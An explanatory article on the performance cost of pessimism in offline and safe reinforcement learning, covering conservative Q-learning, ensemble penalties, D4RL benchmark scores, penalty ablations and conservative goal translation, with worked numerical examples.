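# Measured performance losses from pessimism in offline and constrained reinforcement learning

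## What is pessimism in a learning agent, and how is its price measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. Researchers call such a program pessimistic, or often "conservative", when it chooses actions using deliberately low estimates of their value wherever it has little information. Pessimism guards against serious mistakes, but it also leads the program to pass over actions that would have turned out well. The resulting loss in performance is the price of pessimism.

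Experimenters have measured the performance lost to pessimism in agents that learn from previously recorded data, agents that must stay within a safety limit, planners with uncertain reward functions, and classifiers that can decline to answer. These measurements are also relevant to the more speculative question of what an agent should do when its model of the world changes so much that its goal no longer fits the model.

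### An agent and its estimates

A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse, together with the program that steers it, is an example of an agent. At each moment the agent is in some state (where it stands, what it carries, which doors are open), takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. Here the reward is 100 points for delivering the parcel and minus one for every second on the way. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The return is the total reward of one episode, in this case one delivery, so a 40-second trip has a return of 60. In longer tasks, designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below one.

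A value estimate, or Q-value, is the agent's prediction of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Agents build these estimates largely out of one another. The estimate for an action now is the reward it brings plus the discounted estimate for whatever comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy would take there.

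In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent alternates between acting and learning. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset, which suits settings such as hospitals and roads, where trial and error is dangerous. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the dataset. In the warehouse example, it might be an old controller that nearly always took the long corridor. An out-of-dataset action is one that the dataset rarely or never shows in the current state. Data coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the dataset contains.

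The agent has to estimate the value of actions outside its dataset, with almost nothing to check those estimates against. Some estimates will be too low and others too high, and because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose one that is overestimated. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99 times in 100, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 succeed once in 100, and the dataset contains a single try of each. At least one of those single tries almost certainly succeeded (the chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000), which gives that action a perfect average. The good action has almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its average is lower. An agent that trusts the averages therefore picks a bad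 action nearly every time, even though its dataset contains ample evidence for the good one.

In a task with many steps, such errors spread. An inflated estimate for $a'$ enters the estimates of the states before it, then of the states before those. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that can interact with its environment would try the overrated action, receive less reward than estimated and correct the error, whereas an offline agent cannot, so its errors accumulate with every round of training. The paper reproduces an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which the return at first improved and then fell sharply as training went on. More data did not generally prevent the fall.

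### Forms of caution

The usual remedy offline is to subtract from each estimate an amount that grows with ignorance. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, writes it as

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the plain estimate, $U$ the uncertainty and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. In problems small enough for counting, $U$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the dataset shows the action in that state. This is enough to rescue the agent with 1,000 actions, since a single lucky try now counts for very little. Other methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy or, like conservative Q-learning, push estimates down during training. Levine and colleagues warn that closeness to the behaviour policy can be expensive, because that policy may be much worse than the best one the data could support.

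Safe reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on unsafe events, such as near-collisions with warehouse staff. The designer counts these events in a signal separate from the reward, called the safety cost, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the safety cost under the limit. The performance loss from this form of caution is the reward the agent forgoes. It should not be added to the safety cost, which is a different quantity.

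Sometimes an agent is uncertain about the reward function itself. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an agent that learns to please customers from their clicks on a button that marks a conversation as satisfactory. The agent then finds that smiles predict the same rewards almost perfectly. A reward function based on clicks and one based on smiles now both fit the training data, but they differ when a customer smiles and leaves without clicking. A cautious planner scores each plan by the lowest value that any plausible reward function gives it, or by a softened version of that minimum.

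Finally, an agent may abstain. A selective classifier gives no answer when its confidence is low, and its answer coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly advises people who train policies offline to delay deployment where data coverage is poor until they have more data.

### When the goal needs translating

The central case of *Ontology identification* is a hypothetical machine built to make as much diamond as possible by engineers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The machine's model of the world includes carbon atoms as basic objects, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others. When the machine discovers the nucleus, it adopts a new model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and no longer include carbon atoms.

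Goal translation means restating the old goal in the terms of the new model. "A nucleus with six protons" is the obvious translation of "carbon", but "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons" fits the old goal equally well, because the old model did not include neutrons. Only the first translation includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons.

Conservative goal translation is the policy of acting only in ways that are acceptable under every plausible translation of its goal, and otherwise taking a default action or deferring to a person. The diamond-maker gives up little under this policy when it works with ordinary carbon, which is about 99 per cent carbon-12. It stops when given a store of carbon-14, because making diamonds from it would be a waste under the narrow translation. If its builders would have been glad of carbon-14 diamonds, it loses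 all the diamonds it could have made from that store.

The overlap between translations can also be empty. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that models a corridor as four cells, aims to stand in the rightmost, and then learns that there are five. The right-hand end is still the natural place to stand, though de Blanc allows that, with a bit of a stretch, the goal could mean the cell one step short of it. No cell satisfies both translations, so an agent that must satisfy both can only fall back on its default or ask. De Blanc's own method, a probabilistic map between the two models, involves no such caution and sends the agent to the right-hand end. The designer's choice of which translations to admit as plausible therefore matters a great deal, since one far-fetched candidate is enough to halt the cautious agent in this example.

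Asking the programmers does not fully solve the problem either, because "programmer" is also a term from the old model. *Ontology identification* notes that an agent that can no longer find carbon atoms in its model may have the same difficulty finding its programmers.

### Three comparison agents

To speak of a loss one has to say what the agent would otherwise have had. Write $J$ for the return that a policy really earns on average. Then

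$$\text{price of pessimism} = J(\text{comparison agent}) - J(\text{cautious agent})$$

and the answer depends heavily on the comparison agent. Return to the warehouse, where the robot now chooses among four routes on the strength of an old log. Let the uncertainty be 100 divided by the square root of the number of logged trips, and let the penalty weight be 1.

| Route | Trips in log | Average return in log | Uncertainty | Low estimate | True average return |
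|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (default) | 10,000 | 60 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| Side aisle | 400 | 70 | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Ramp | 25 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Yard | 4 | 95 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

The pessimistic robot takes the side aisle, which has the highest low estimate, and earns 70. The best possible policy takes the ramp and earns 90, so the performance loss relative to it is 20. A neutral robot, which maximises expected value without pessimism, drives into the yard because it has the highest average estimate, and earns 55. Relative to the neutral robot, the loss is −15, meaning the pessimistic robot did better. The default action earns 60, so the loss relative to it is −10.

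Theorists mostly compare an agent with the best possible policy and call the shortfall regret or suboptimality. This standard is severe because it attributes to pessimism losses that come from missing data. Even the neutral robot, with the same log, falls 35 short of the best policy. When the dataset covers only one policy, Che therefore recommends aiming only to do about as well as that policy.

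Comparing with the neutral agent isolates the effect of pessimism better, but on a single dataset the result is partly luck. If the four yard trips had averaged 75 instead of 95, the neutral robot would have taken the ramp and earned 90. The price would then have been +20, with no change in what the pessimistic robot did. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of choice, where an agent adds to each action's average a bonus or penalty proportional to one over the square root of its count. The pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions have nearly the same worst-case guarantee on regret. On particular problems they differ a good deal, and none is always best. If the data cover only bad actions, for example, the pessimistic version picks a bad action while the optimistic one tries something else. Xiao and colleagues still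 see a reason to favour pessimism when there are many actions, since it needs good coverage of only one good action, while optimism needs good coverage of all the worse ones. The result of comparing a pessimistic agent with a neutral one therefore depends partly on the datasets.

The default action matters most to anyone who already has a working system. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) shows that the policy with the best worst-case return may perform worse than the policy already in use when the dataset does not cover everything the existing policy does. If the robot's log had come from another building and contained no corridor trips, the robot would have lowered its estimate of its own default. The remedy is to be pessimistic about the difference between the new policy and the old. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with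 the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data, as its reference. Keeping to the behaviour policy makes the difference zero, so under the method's assumptions the learned policy cannot be worse, whatever the penalty weight. *ARMOR* extends the guarantee to any reference policy. Xie and colleagues also observe that maximising worst-case return, minimising worst-case regret and maximising guaranteed improvement over a reference generally lead to different policies when data are incomplete, and that the right aim cannot be determined by calculation.

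In the literature on goals, the default is often to leave the world as it is. The research proposal *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* assumes that things go on in an "adequate" way without the agent. It predicts that a first agent that learns caution from such a world will be "far too conservative", but gives no measurement.

### Value error and lost return

A low estimate is not in itself a loss. Suppose the robot's estimates were exactly right: 60, 70, 90 and 55. Subtract 40 from all of them and the robot still takes the ramp; every estimate is wrong by 40 and the return is the same as before. Subtract 40 from the ramp alone and the robot takes the side aisle, at a loss of 20. The average error is now only 10, a quarter of what it was, and yet this is the case in which the robot loses something. (Had the ramp's estimate dropped by 15, to 75, nothing would have changed.)

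Buckman and colleagues make the point general. Let $\hat{J}$ be the estimated return of a policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \inf_{\pi}\Big([J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + [J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)]\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\Big(\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\Big)$$

The first term is the smallest value, over all policies, of a policy's shortfall plus its underestimation, so it is small if even one good policy has a reasonably accurate estimate. The last term is the largest overestimate of any policy, so one large overestimate is enough to make it large. For the neutral robot in the table, the first term is 90 − 95 = −5 and the last is the yard's 95 − 55 = 40. They add up to 35, which equals the robot's actual loss. For the pessimistic robot, the first term rises to 90 − 65 = 25, while the last drops to −1 because every estimate is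 now at least 1 below the true value. The bound is 24, and the actual loss is 20.

Pessimism trades overestimation for underestimation, and it helps only if it lowers the estimates for some actions more than others. Subtracting a large constant from every estimate "would achieve nothing", as Buckman and colleagues put it, because the first term grows by as much as the last one shrinks.

### The normalised score

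To measure lost return one has to run the policy. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, therefore paired each dataset in their offline benchmark, typically a million steps long, with a simulator in which researchers can test what an agent has learned. Since raw returns differ in scale from task to task, D4RL reports a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of a reference expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}$$

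A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formula and lists reference returns for HalfCheetah of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert, so one point on that task is worth about 124 units of return. An agent that earns a return of 5,927 scores 50. If added pessimism lowers its score to 40, it has lost about 1,240 units of return.

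The expert is only a reference policy, so scores can exceed 100, and the gap between a score and 100 is not exactly the performance loss relative to the best possible policy. Measuring the loss relative to the default requires the behaviour policy's own score, and measuring it relative to a neutral agent requires a second agent trained on the same data without the penalty. All datasets for one environment share the same two reference returns, so it is fair to compare an agent trained on a random policy's data with one trained on a half-trained policy's data. Comparisons across environments are less reliable. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, a ten-point drop means ten more failures in a hundred attempts, while in HalfCheetah it means a somewhat slower run. An average score over both therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount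 of return.

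## How far below the truth do conservative value estimates fall?

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning, or CQL, the starting point for much of the later work on offline pessimism. CQL lowers the value estimates of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy does, without calculating how uncertain each estimate is. Kumar and colleagues worked out how far this lowers the estimates and measured the result on a simulated robot.

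### The three terms of conservative Q-learning

Ordinary training reduces the Bellman error, which is the squared difference between the estimate for a recorded action and a target. The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the current estimate is 50, the reward is 2, the next estimate is 60 and the discount is 0.9, then the target is 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 56, and training moves the estimate from 50 towards 56. But the 60 may be an inflated estimate for an action that isn't in the dataset, which would make the target too high.

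CQL keeps the Bellman error and adds two terms. One pushes down the estimates for actions that the learned policy would take. The other pushes up the estimates for actions in the dataset. Together they give

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\pi$ the learned policy, $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy, $y$ the target and $\alpha$ the penalty weight. Levine and colleagues describe the Bellman error as an anchor: it holds the estimates for dataset actions in place, so that with a suitable $\alpha$ the penalty falls mostly on high estimates for out-of-dataset actions.

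When the agent keeps its estimates in a table, one can solve for the minimum exactly. Each round of training then gives

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The value estimate falls for actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and it falls a great deal if the behaviour policy hardly ever took them. It rises a little for actions that the learned policy takes less often. In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a variant that pushes down a soft maximum over all actions, which lowers the highest estimates the most.

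### The lower bound

Averaging the penalty over the learned policy's actions gives the shortfall that one round of training introduces in a state, per unit of penalty weight:

$$d(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

The expression on the right is a sum of squares over positive numbers. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Since a low estimate for the next state enters the target for the present one, the shortfalls of all later states add up. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

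$$\hat V(s) \le V(s) - \alpha\big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} d\,\big](s) + \left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\right](s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the true value of the learned policy from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the value that CQL predicts. The matrix $P^\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and the inverse matrix sums a quantity over the states the agent will visit, discounting later states more. The last term allows for sampling error. In it, $n$ is the number of times each state appears in the dataset, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $C$ depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are.

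If the penalty weight is large enough to offset the sampling error, CQL does not overestimate the value of the policy it has learned. The weight needed falls as the dataset grows. The guarantee covers the policy's average value in a state, so CQL may still overestimate the value of particular actions in the dataset.

Suppose, for example, that there is only one state, every action returns to it, and there is enough data to make sampling error negligible. The penalty weight is 1.

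| Action | Behaviour policy | Learned policy | Change to the estimate in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4 |

The learned policy takes each action half the time, so the one-step shortfall is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 1.78. The same shortfall recurs at every later step, so the total is 1.78/(1 − $\gamma$), or about 17.8 at a discount of 0.9 and about 178 at 0.99. If the learned policy had also chosen A nine times in ten, both changes and the total would have been zero at any discount.

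Without the push-up term, CQL would lower its value estimate for A by 0.56 and for B by 5, an average of 2.78 per step, or 278 in total at a discount of 0.99. It would underestimate even a learned policy identical to the behaviour policy, by 1 per step and 100 in total.

### Shortfall and lost return

Most of the 178 shortfall doesn't affect what the agent does, because both actions lead back to the same undervalued state. A's estimate is 175.6 too low and B's is 180 too low, so the comparison shifts by only 4.44 in favour of A. The shift is the same at a discount of 0.9. Kumar and colleagues call CQL "gap-expanding" because, with a large enough weight, it widens the difference in estimated value between dataset actions and other actions. The shift can be larger in a problem with many states, because different actions lead to states with different shortfalls.

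The agent loses return when the shift keeps it from the better action. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect looks for the policy with the highest return in a model built from the dataset, minus a charge for departing from the behaviour policy. In the one-state example the charge is $\alpha d/(1-\gamma)$. Say that B pays 3 more per step than A:

| Penalty weight | How often the resulting policy takes B | Reward lost per step | Value shortfall at discount 0.99 |
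|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 90 |

The lighter penalty produces the larger error in the value estimate but does not reduce the agent's return. It lets the agent move all the way to B, far from the behaviour policy, and the estimate falls further below the true value as that distance grows.

Even accurate estimates don't guarantee a good choice. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives the first calculation of how much data CQL needs when it uses function approximation instead of a table of values. The paper splits the loss into estimation error and the difficulty of choosing safely among the value functions that still fit the data. One of its constructions is like a building where the first action leads, through one of many corridors, to room A or room B. In room B, the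 dataset includes an action that gives a reward of 1. In room A, one of two other actions gives a reward of 1, but the dataset includes neither. The agent can therefore know that both rooms are worth exactly 1 and still have to guess which action to take in room A.

To be safe, the agent has to find out which first action leads to room B. It can identify that action by its slightly higher reward, but detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. The other way is to find the same corridor in two separate records, which is unlikely when there are many corridors.

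### Predicted and actual returns

Kumar and colleagues also measured the gap after training agents on three D4RL datasets for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They subtracted the discounted return each policy earned from the value its estimator had predicted, so negative numbers in the table are underestimates.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the push-up term | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
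|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | +3.71 million | +24,050 | +65.93 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399.46 |
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4.32 |

In the fourth and fifth columns, the agent uses the lowest of its networks' predictions, with no penalty for actions outside the dataset. BEAR is an older method that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

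All these numbers are in units of discounted reward and can't be converted into normalised scores, which use undiscounted returns. A hopper that runs well earns about 3 per step, which adds up to roughly 300 at the usual discount of 0.99. CQL's shortfall of 43 is about a seventh of that, and its shortfall of 7 is only a few per cent. An error of 26 trillion means that the estimates bear no relation to the rewards. Larger ensembles mostly did better, but on the medium dataset the error was 438 million with four networks and 1.12 trillion with ten. None of the ensembles underestimated the true values.

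Dropping the push-up term increased the shortfall by 108, 12 and 149. By the one-state arithmetic, the increase should be 100 times the penalty weight at a discount of 0.99, so two of the three figures are about right for a weight near 1. This is a loose check, since the training procedure adjusts the weight automatically and each run ends with a different policy. The table also covers only one robot.

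### Pessimism through ensembles

CQL's penalty on an action depends on the action's share of the records. If B makes up a tenth of them, the penalty on it is 4 in the example above, whether the dataset holds ten trials of B or ten million. An ensemble comes closer to measuring how uncertain the value estimates are. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar where the data determine the value and to differ elsewhere, so the designer can use the mean of the estimates minus some multiple of their standard deviation as the low estimate.

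The way the networks' training targets are set is crucial. With independent targets, each network builds its targets from its own estimate for the next state, and the designer applies pessimism only at the end, when combining the networks. With shared targets, the designer applies pessimism at every step and trains all the networks towards the same lowered number. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that shared targets, which were the usual practice, can make the agent optimistic, even though they sound more cautious.

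Their analysis concerns very wide networks. Let $e$ be the part of a network's random starting values that one round of training leaves behind. Let $C$ be a matrix that records how strongly the estimate for one state and action pulls on the estimate for another, and let $M = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$ be its accumulated effect over many rounds. The two penalties are then

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(M e)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]}$$

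The shared penalty can be negative because it multiplies positive numbers by $M$, which may have negative entries. For example, if one action's estimate has its own spread of 1 and depends, with a weight of −0.45, on another estimate whose spread is 3, the shared penalty is 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35, and subtracting it raises the estimate. With independent targets, the errors pass through each network separately, and the penalty is a square root, so it can't be negative. If the errors are uncorrelated, the penalty in this example is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.35^2}$, or about 1.68.

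Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, with linear models, random data and a discount of 0.5, to check how easily an intended penalty can become a bonus. They discarded the runs in which training might diverge. In 221 of the runs, the penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action. Their own method uses independent targets and typically subtracts four or eight standard deviations. It failed on the harder maze tasks when they switched it to shared targets. On narrow datasets, such as recordings of an expert, it could also need a CQL-style penalty. They suggest that networks can't predict that an action is bad if it never appeared in their training data.

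### Milder penalties

Several later methods try to remove the unnecessary part of the shortfall. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) isolates it in Pendulum, a task in which the action is a single number between −2 and 2. The behaviour policy chooses uniformly from that range, while the policy under evaluation stays close to 0. The dataset has plenty of actions near 0, so ordinary training would estimate their values well. CQL still lowers those estimates, because the evaluated policy takes these actions more often than the behaviour policy did. By the formula for $d(s)$, the shortfall in such a state is about 4.6 times the penalty weight. Setting the weight to zero would remove the shortfall here, but the penalty is needed when the dataset is clustered around −1 and 1, because actions near 0 are then rare.

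Their remedy scales the penalty by the average, over the policy's actions, of

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{\tau}}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}\right)$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is an estimate of the behaviour policy and $\tau$ a threshold for its log-probability. Actions rarer than the threshold count in full, and an action four times as common counts for a quarter. With a larger dataset the designer can lower the threshold. On three hopper and HalfCheetah datasets, Yeom and colleagues found that CQL's squared estimation error grew as they raised the penalty weight. At a weight of zero the error became so large that training broke down.

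*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how far the estimate for an out-of-dataset action can fall. It trains the estimate towards a value just below that of the best dataset action in the same state. If the dataset actions are worth 60 and 70, an unseen action gets slightly less than 70. If its true value is 90, the agent will still miss it, because the dataset action still ranks higher. The benefit comes from how networks generalise. A heavy penalty makes the estimates drop sharply at the edge of the data, and Lyu and colleagues argue that this drop hinders learning on both sides of the edge.

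In practice nobody knows exactly which actions the behaviour policy could have taken. Lyu and colleagues train a second network to imitate it, sample ten actions from that network, and use the highest value estimate among them as the target. Some of these actions may lie outside the dataset. Their bound on the resulting overestimate is $(1-(1-2\epsilon)^{N})\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the imitation error, $N$ the number of sampled actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. The guarantee is weak, because even with an imitation error of 0.01, ten sampled actions and a discount of 0.99, it allows an overestimate of 18 times the largest reward. Keeping the pessimism mild also depends on tuning. The estimates collapsed when the Bellman error had half the weight in training or less, and Lyu and colleagues recommend at least 0.7.

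Other methods change where pessimism is applied. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes out-of-dataset actions whose values are easy to estimate from those whose values are hard to estimate, which makes the estimates less conservative overall. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) adds a term to the Bellman target that rewards imitation of the dataset.

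*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then an estimate. The new target is a weighted average of targets that use one or more recorded rewards before the estimate, up to five in the experiments. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight goes to targets with more recorded rewards, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary target. Because the recorded rewards come from the behaviour policy, training converges to the value of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight $\lambda$, and the learned policy, with weight $1-\lambda$.

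This multiplies the shortfall by $1-\lambda$. In the one-state example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture takes A 70 per cent of the time, and the shortfall at a discount of 0.9 drops from 17.8 to 8.9. The recorded rewards already keep the estimates near the behaviour policy's value, so a small penalty weight is enough to prevent overestimation. The drawback is that the agent is tied more closely to the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh's bound on the loss relative to the best policy contains a term that grows with $\lambda$ and with the distance between the best policy and the behaviour policy, and they acknowledge that the ordinary one-step target may work better on low-quality datasets.

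## When does pessimism raise an offline agent's score, and when does it lower it?

Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL's scores with those of soft actor-critic, the online algorithm on which they built CQL. Soft actor-critic trains a critic to estimate values and an actor to choose actions with high estimated values. CQL adds its penalty to the critic's training, in about 20 lines of code, and changes almost nothing else. Soft actor-critic can therefore serve as the neutral agent, although its scores come from Fu and colleagues and not from a new run alongside CQL.

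| Dataset | Soft actor-critic | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | −4.3 | 44.4 | 36.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.9 | 79.2 | 6.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper, random | 11.3 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Walker2d, random | 4.1 | 7.0 | 1.6 |

The scores are normalised. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot. The medium datasets were collected by a half-trained policy, and the random datasets were collected by a random policy. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions.

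On the medium datasets, pessimism raises the score by 49, 57 and 78 points relative to the neutral agent. Without the penalty, the agent does about as badly as a random policy, because it chooses actions whose value its critic greatly overestimates. Over all 18 locomotion datasets in the comparison, soft actor-critic averages 6.1 and CQL 71.7. In AntMaze, soft actor-critic never reached the goal on any of the six datasets, while CQL reached it in 15 to 84 per cent of attempts.

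The penalty makes little difference on random data. A random policy tries a wide range of actions, so the dataset leaves out fewer actions whose value the critic could overestimate. The unpenalised agent outscored the penalised one on only one of the 18 datasets, Hopper-random, by half a point.

When the recorded behaviour is good, imitation is a stronger baseline than soft actor-critic. On the HalfCheetah expert dataset, behavioural cloning scored 107.0 and CQL 104.8. The gap was wider on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen. Cloning scored 56.9 and CQL 39.2 on data that mixed human demonstrations with attempts by a policy trained to imitate them.

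### A neutral agent that works

Soft actor-critic is a weak neutral agent, since its value estimates diverge on offline data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger one, NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"). NEUBAY trains 128 world models on the dataset to predict the next state and the reward, and keeps the best 100. Each represents one way the environment might work. To train the policy, NEUBAY starts from a recorded history, picks a world model at random, and lets the policy act in that model's simulation. The policy learns to maximise its average return over all the models. Because the policy has a memory, it can adjust its behaviour within an episode as it finds out which models fit the environment.

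Something still has to keep the value estimates from running away, and here long simulations do the job. A simulation of $H$ steps gives the training target

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^H\, Q(s_H, a_H)$$

where only the last term depends on the critic. At a discount of 0.99, an inflated estimate passes 95 per cent of its error on to the target after five steps, but only 8 per cent after 256. NEUBAY's simulations typically run for 64 to 512 steps. They stop when the world models disagree with one another more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold so that most simulations ended within about ten steps, the average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation. An agent can thus do without a penalty if it has some other protection against its own inflated estimates.

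### Adding the penalty back

One can test how pessimism affects the score by adding controlled amounts of it to a neutral agent that learns well. Ni and colleagues subtracted a penalty from every simulated reward. The penalty was the models' disagreement about the action, divided by the average disagreement in the dataset and multiplied by a penalty weight. At a weight of 1, an action of average uncertainty loses one unit of reward, about a third of what a good hopper agent earns per step.

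| Benchmark | Weight 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL, but the policies that collected its data varied their actions less, so its coverage is narrower. Adroit is the robotic-hand benchmark. The last two rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY already scored about zero.

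On D4RL locomotion, light penalties make no difference, but a penalty weight of 1 lowers the score by 7 points and a weight of 5 lowers it by 23. On NeoRL, the score declines starting with the smallest penalty. On Adroit, the score falls and then partly recovers as the penalty grows, but with only three datasets that could easily be noise. On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty causes a severe loss, and the largest causes a slightly smaller loss than the others.

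These figures probably overstate the loss. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset, a learning rate and the share of recorded data in training, by testing finished policies in the real simulator with the penalty weight at zero. They reused those settings for the penalised agents, which might have done better with their own. The agent at weight zero is also somewhat pessimistic, because its critic builds targets from the lower of two estimates drawn at random from ten, and its simulations stop where the models become unreliable. The table therefore measures the effect of adding pessimism to the modest amount that every agent in it shares.

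Some tasks also improve substantially, which the averages don't show. With a suitable penalty, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium, from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a dataset of human pen manipulation. Each dataset needed a different weight. Using the best weight for each of the two hopper datasets, and zero for the other ten, would raise the D4RL average from 80.1 to about 86.4, above the best competing method's 83.6. Choosing weights after seeing the scores overstates the penalty's benefit, because scores vary between training runs (on hopper-random, the unpenalised agent's standard deviation was 28.5). Still, much of the loss in the table comes from applying one weight to datasets that need different ones.

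Dataset quality explains part of the variation. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets but hardly affected scores on the medium-expert datasets, which combine data from a half-trained policy with data from an expert.

### A bandit with one unknown arm

Ni and colleagues use a two-armed slot machine to show why neutrality works better with low-quality data. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm A, which has a 50% chance of paying 1, and none of arm B. The reward models' predictions for A are close together. Their predictions for B are spread about ten times as widely, with some above A's payout and some below.

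With a heavy enough penalty, the agent always pulls A and averages 0.5 per pull. The neutral agent learns to try B for a while and then settle on whichever arm pays more. Ni and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in episodes of 100 pulls, on machines where B paid out 1, 30, 55, 70 or 99 per cent of the time. The neutral agent did slightly worse than the cautious one when B was the worse arm, and clearly better when B was the better one.

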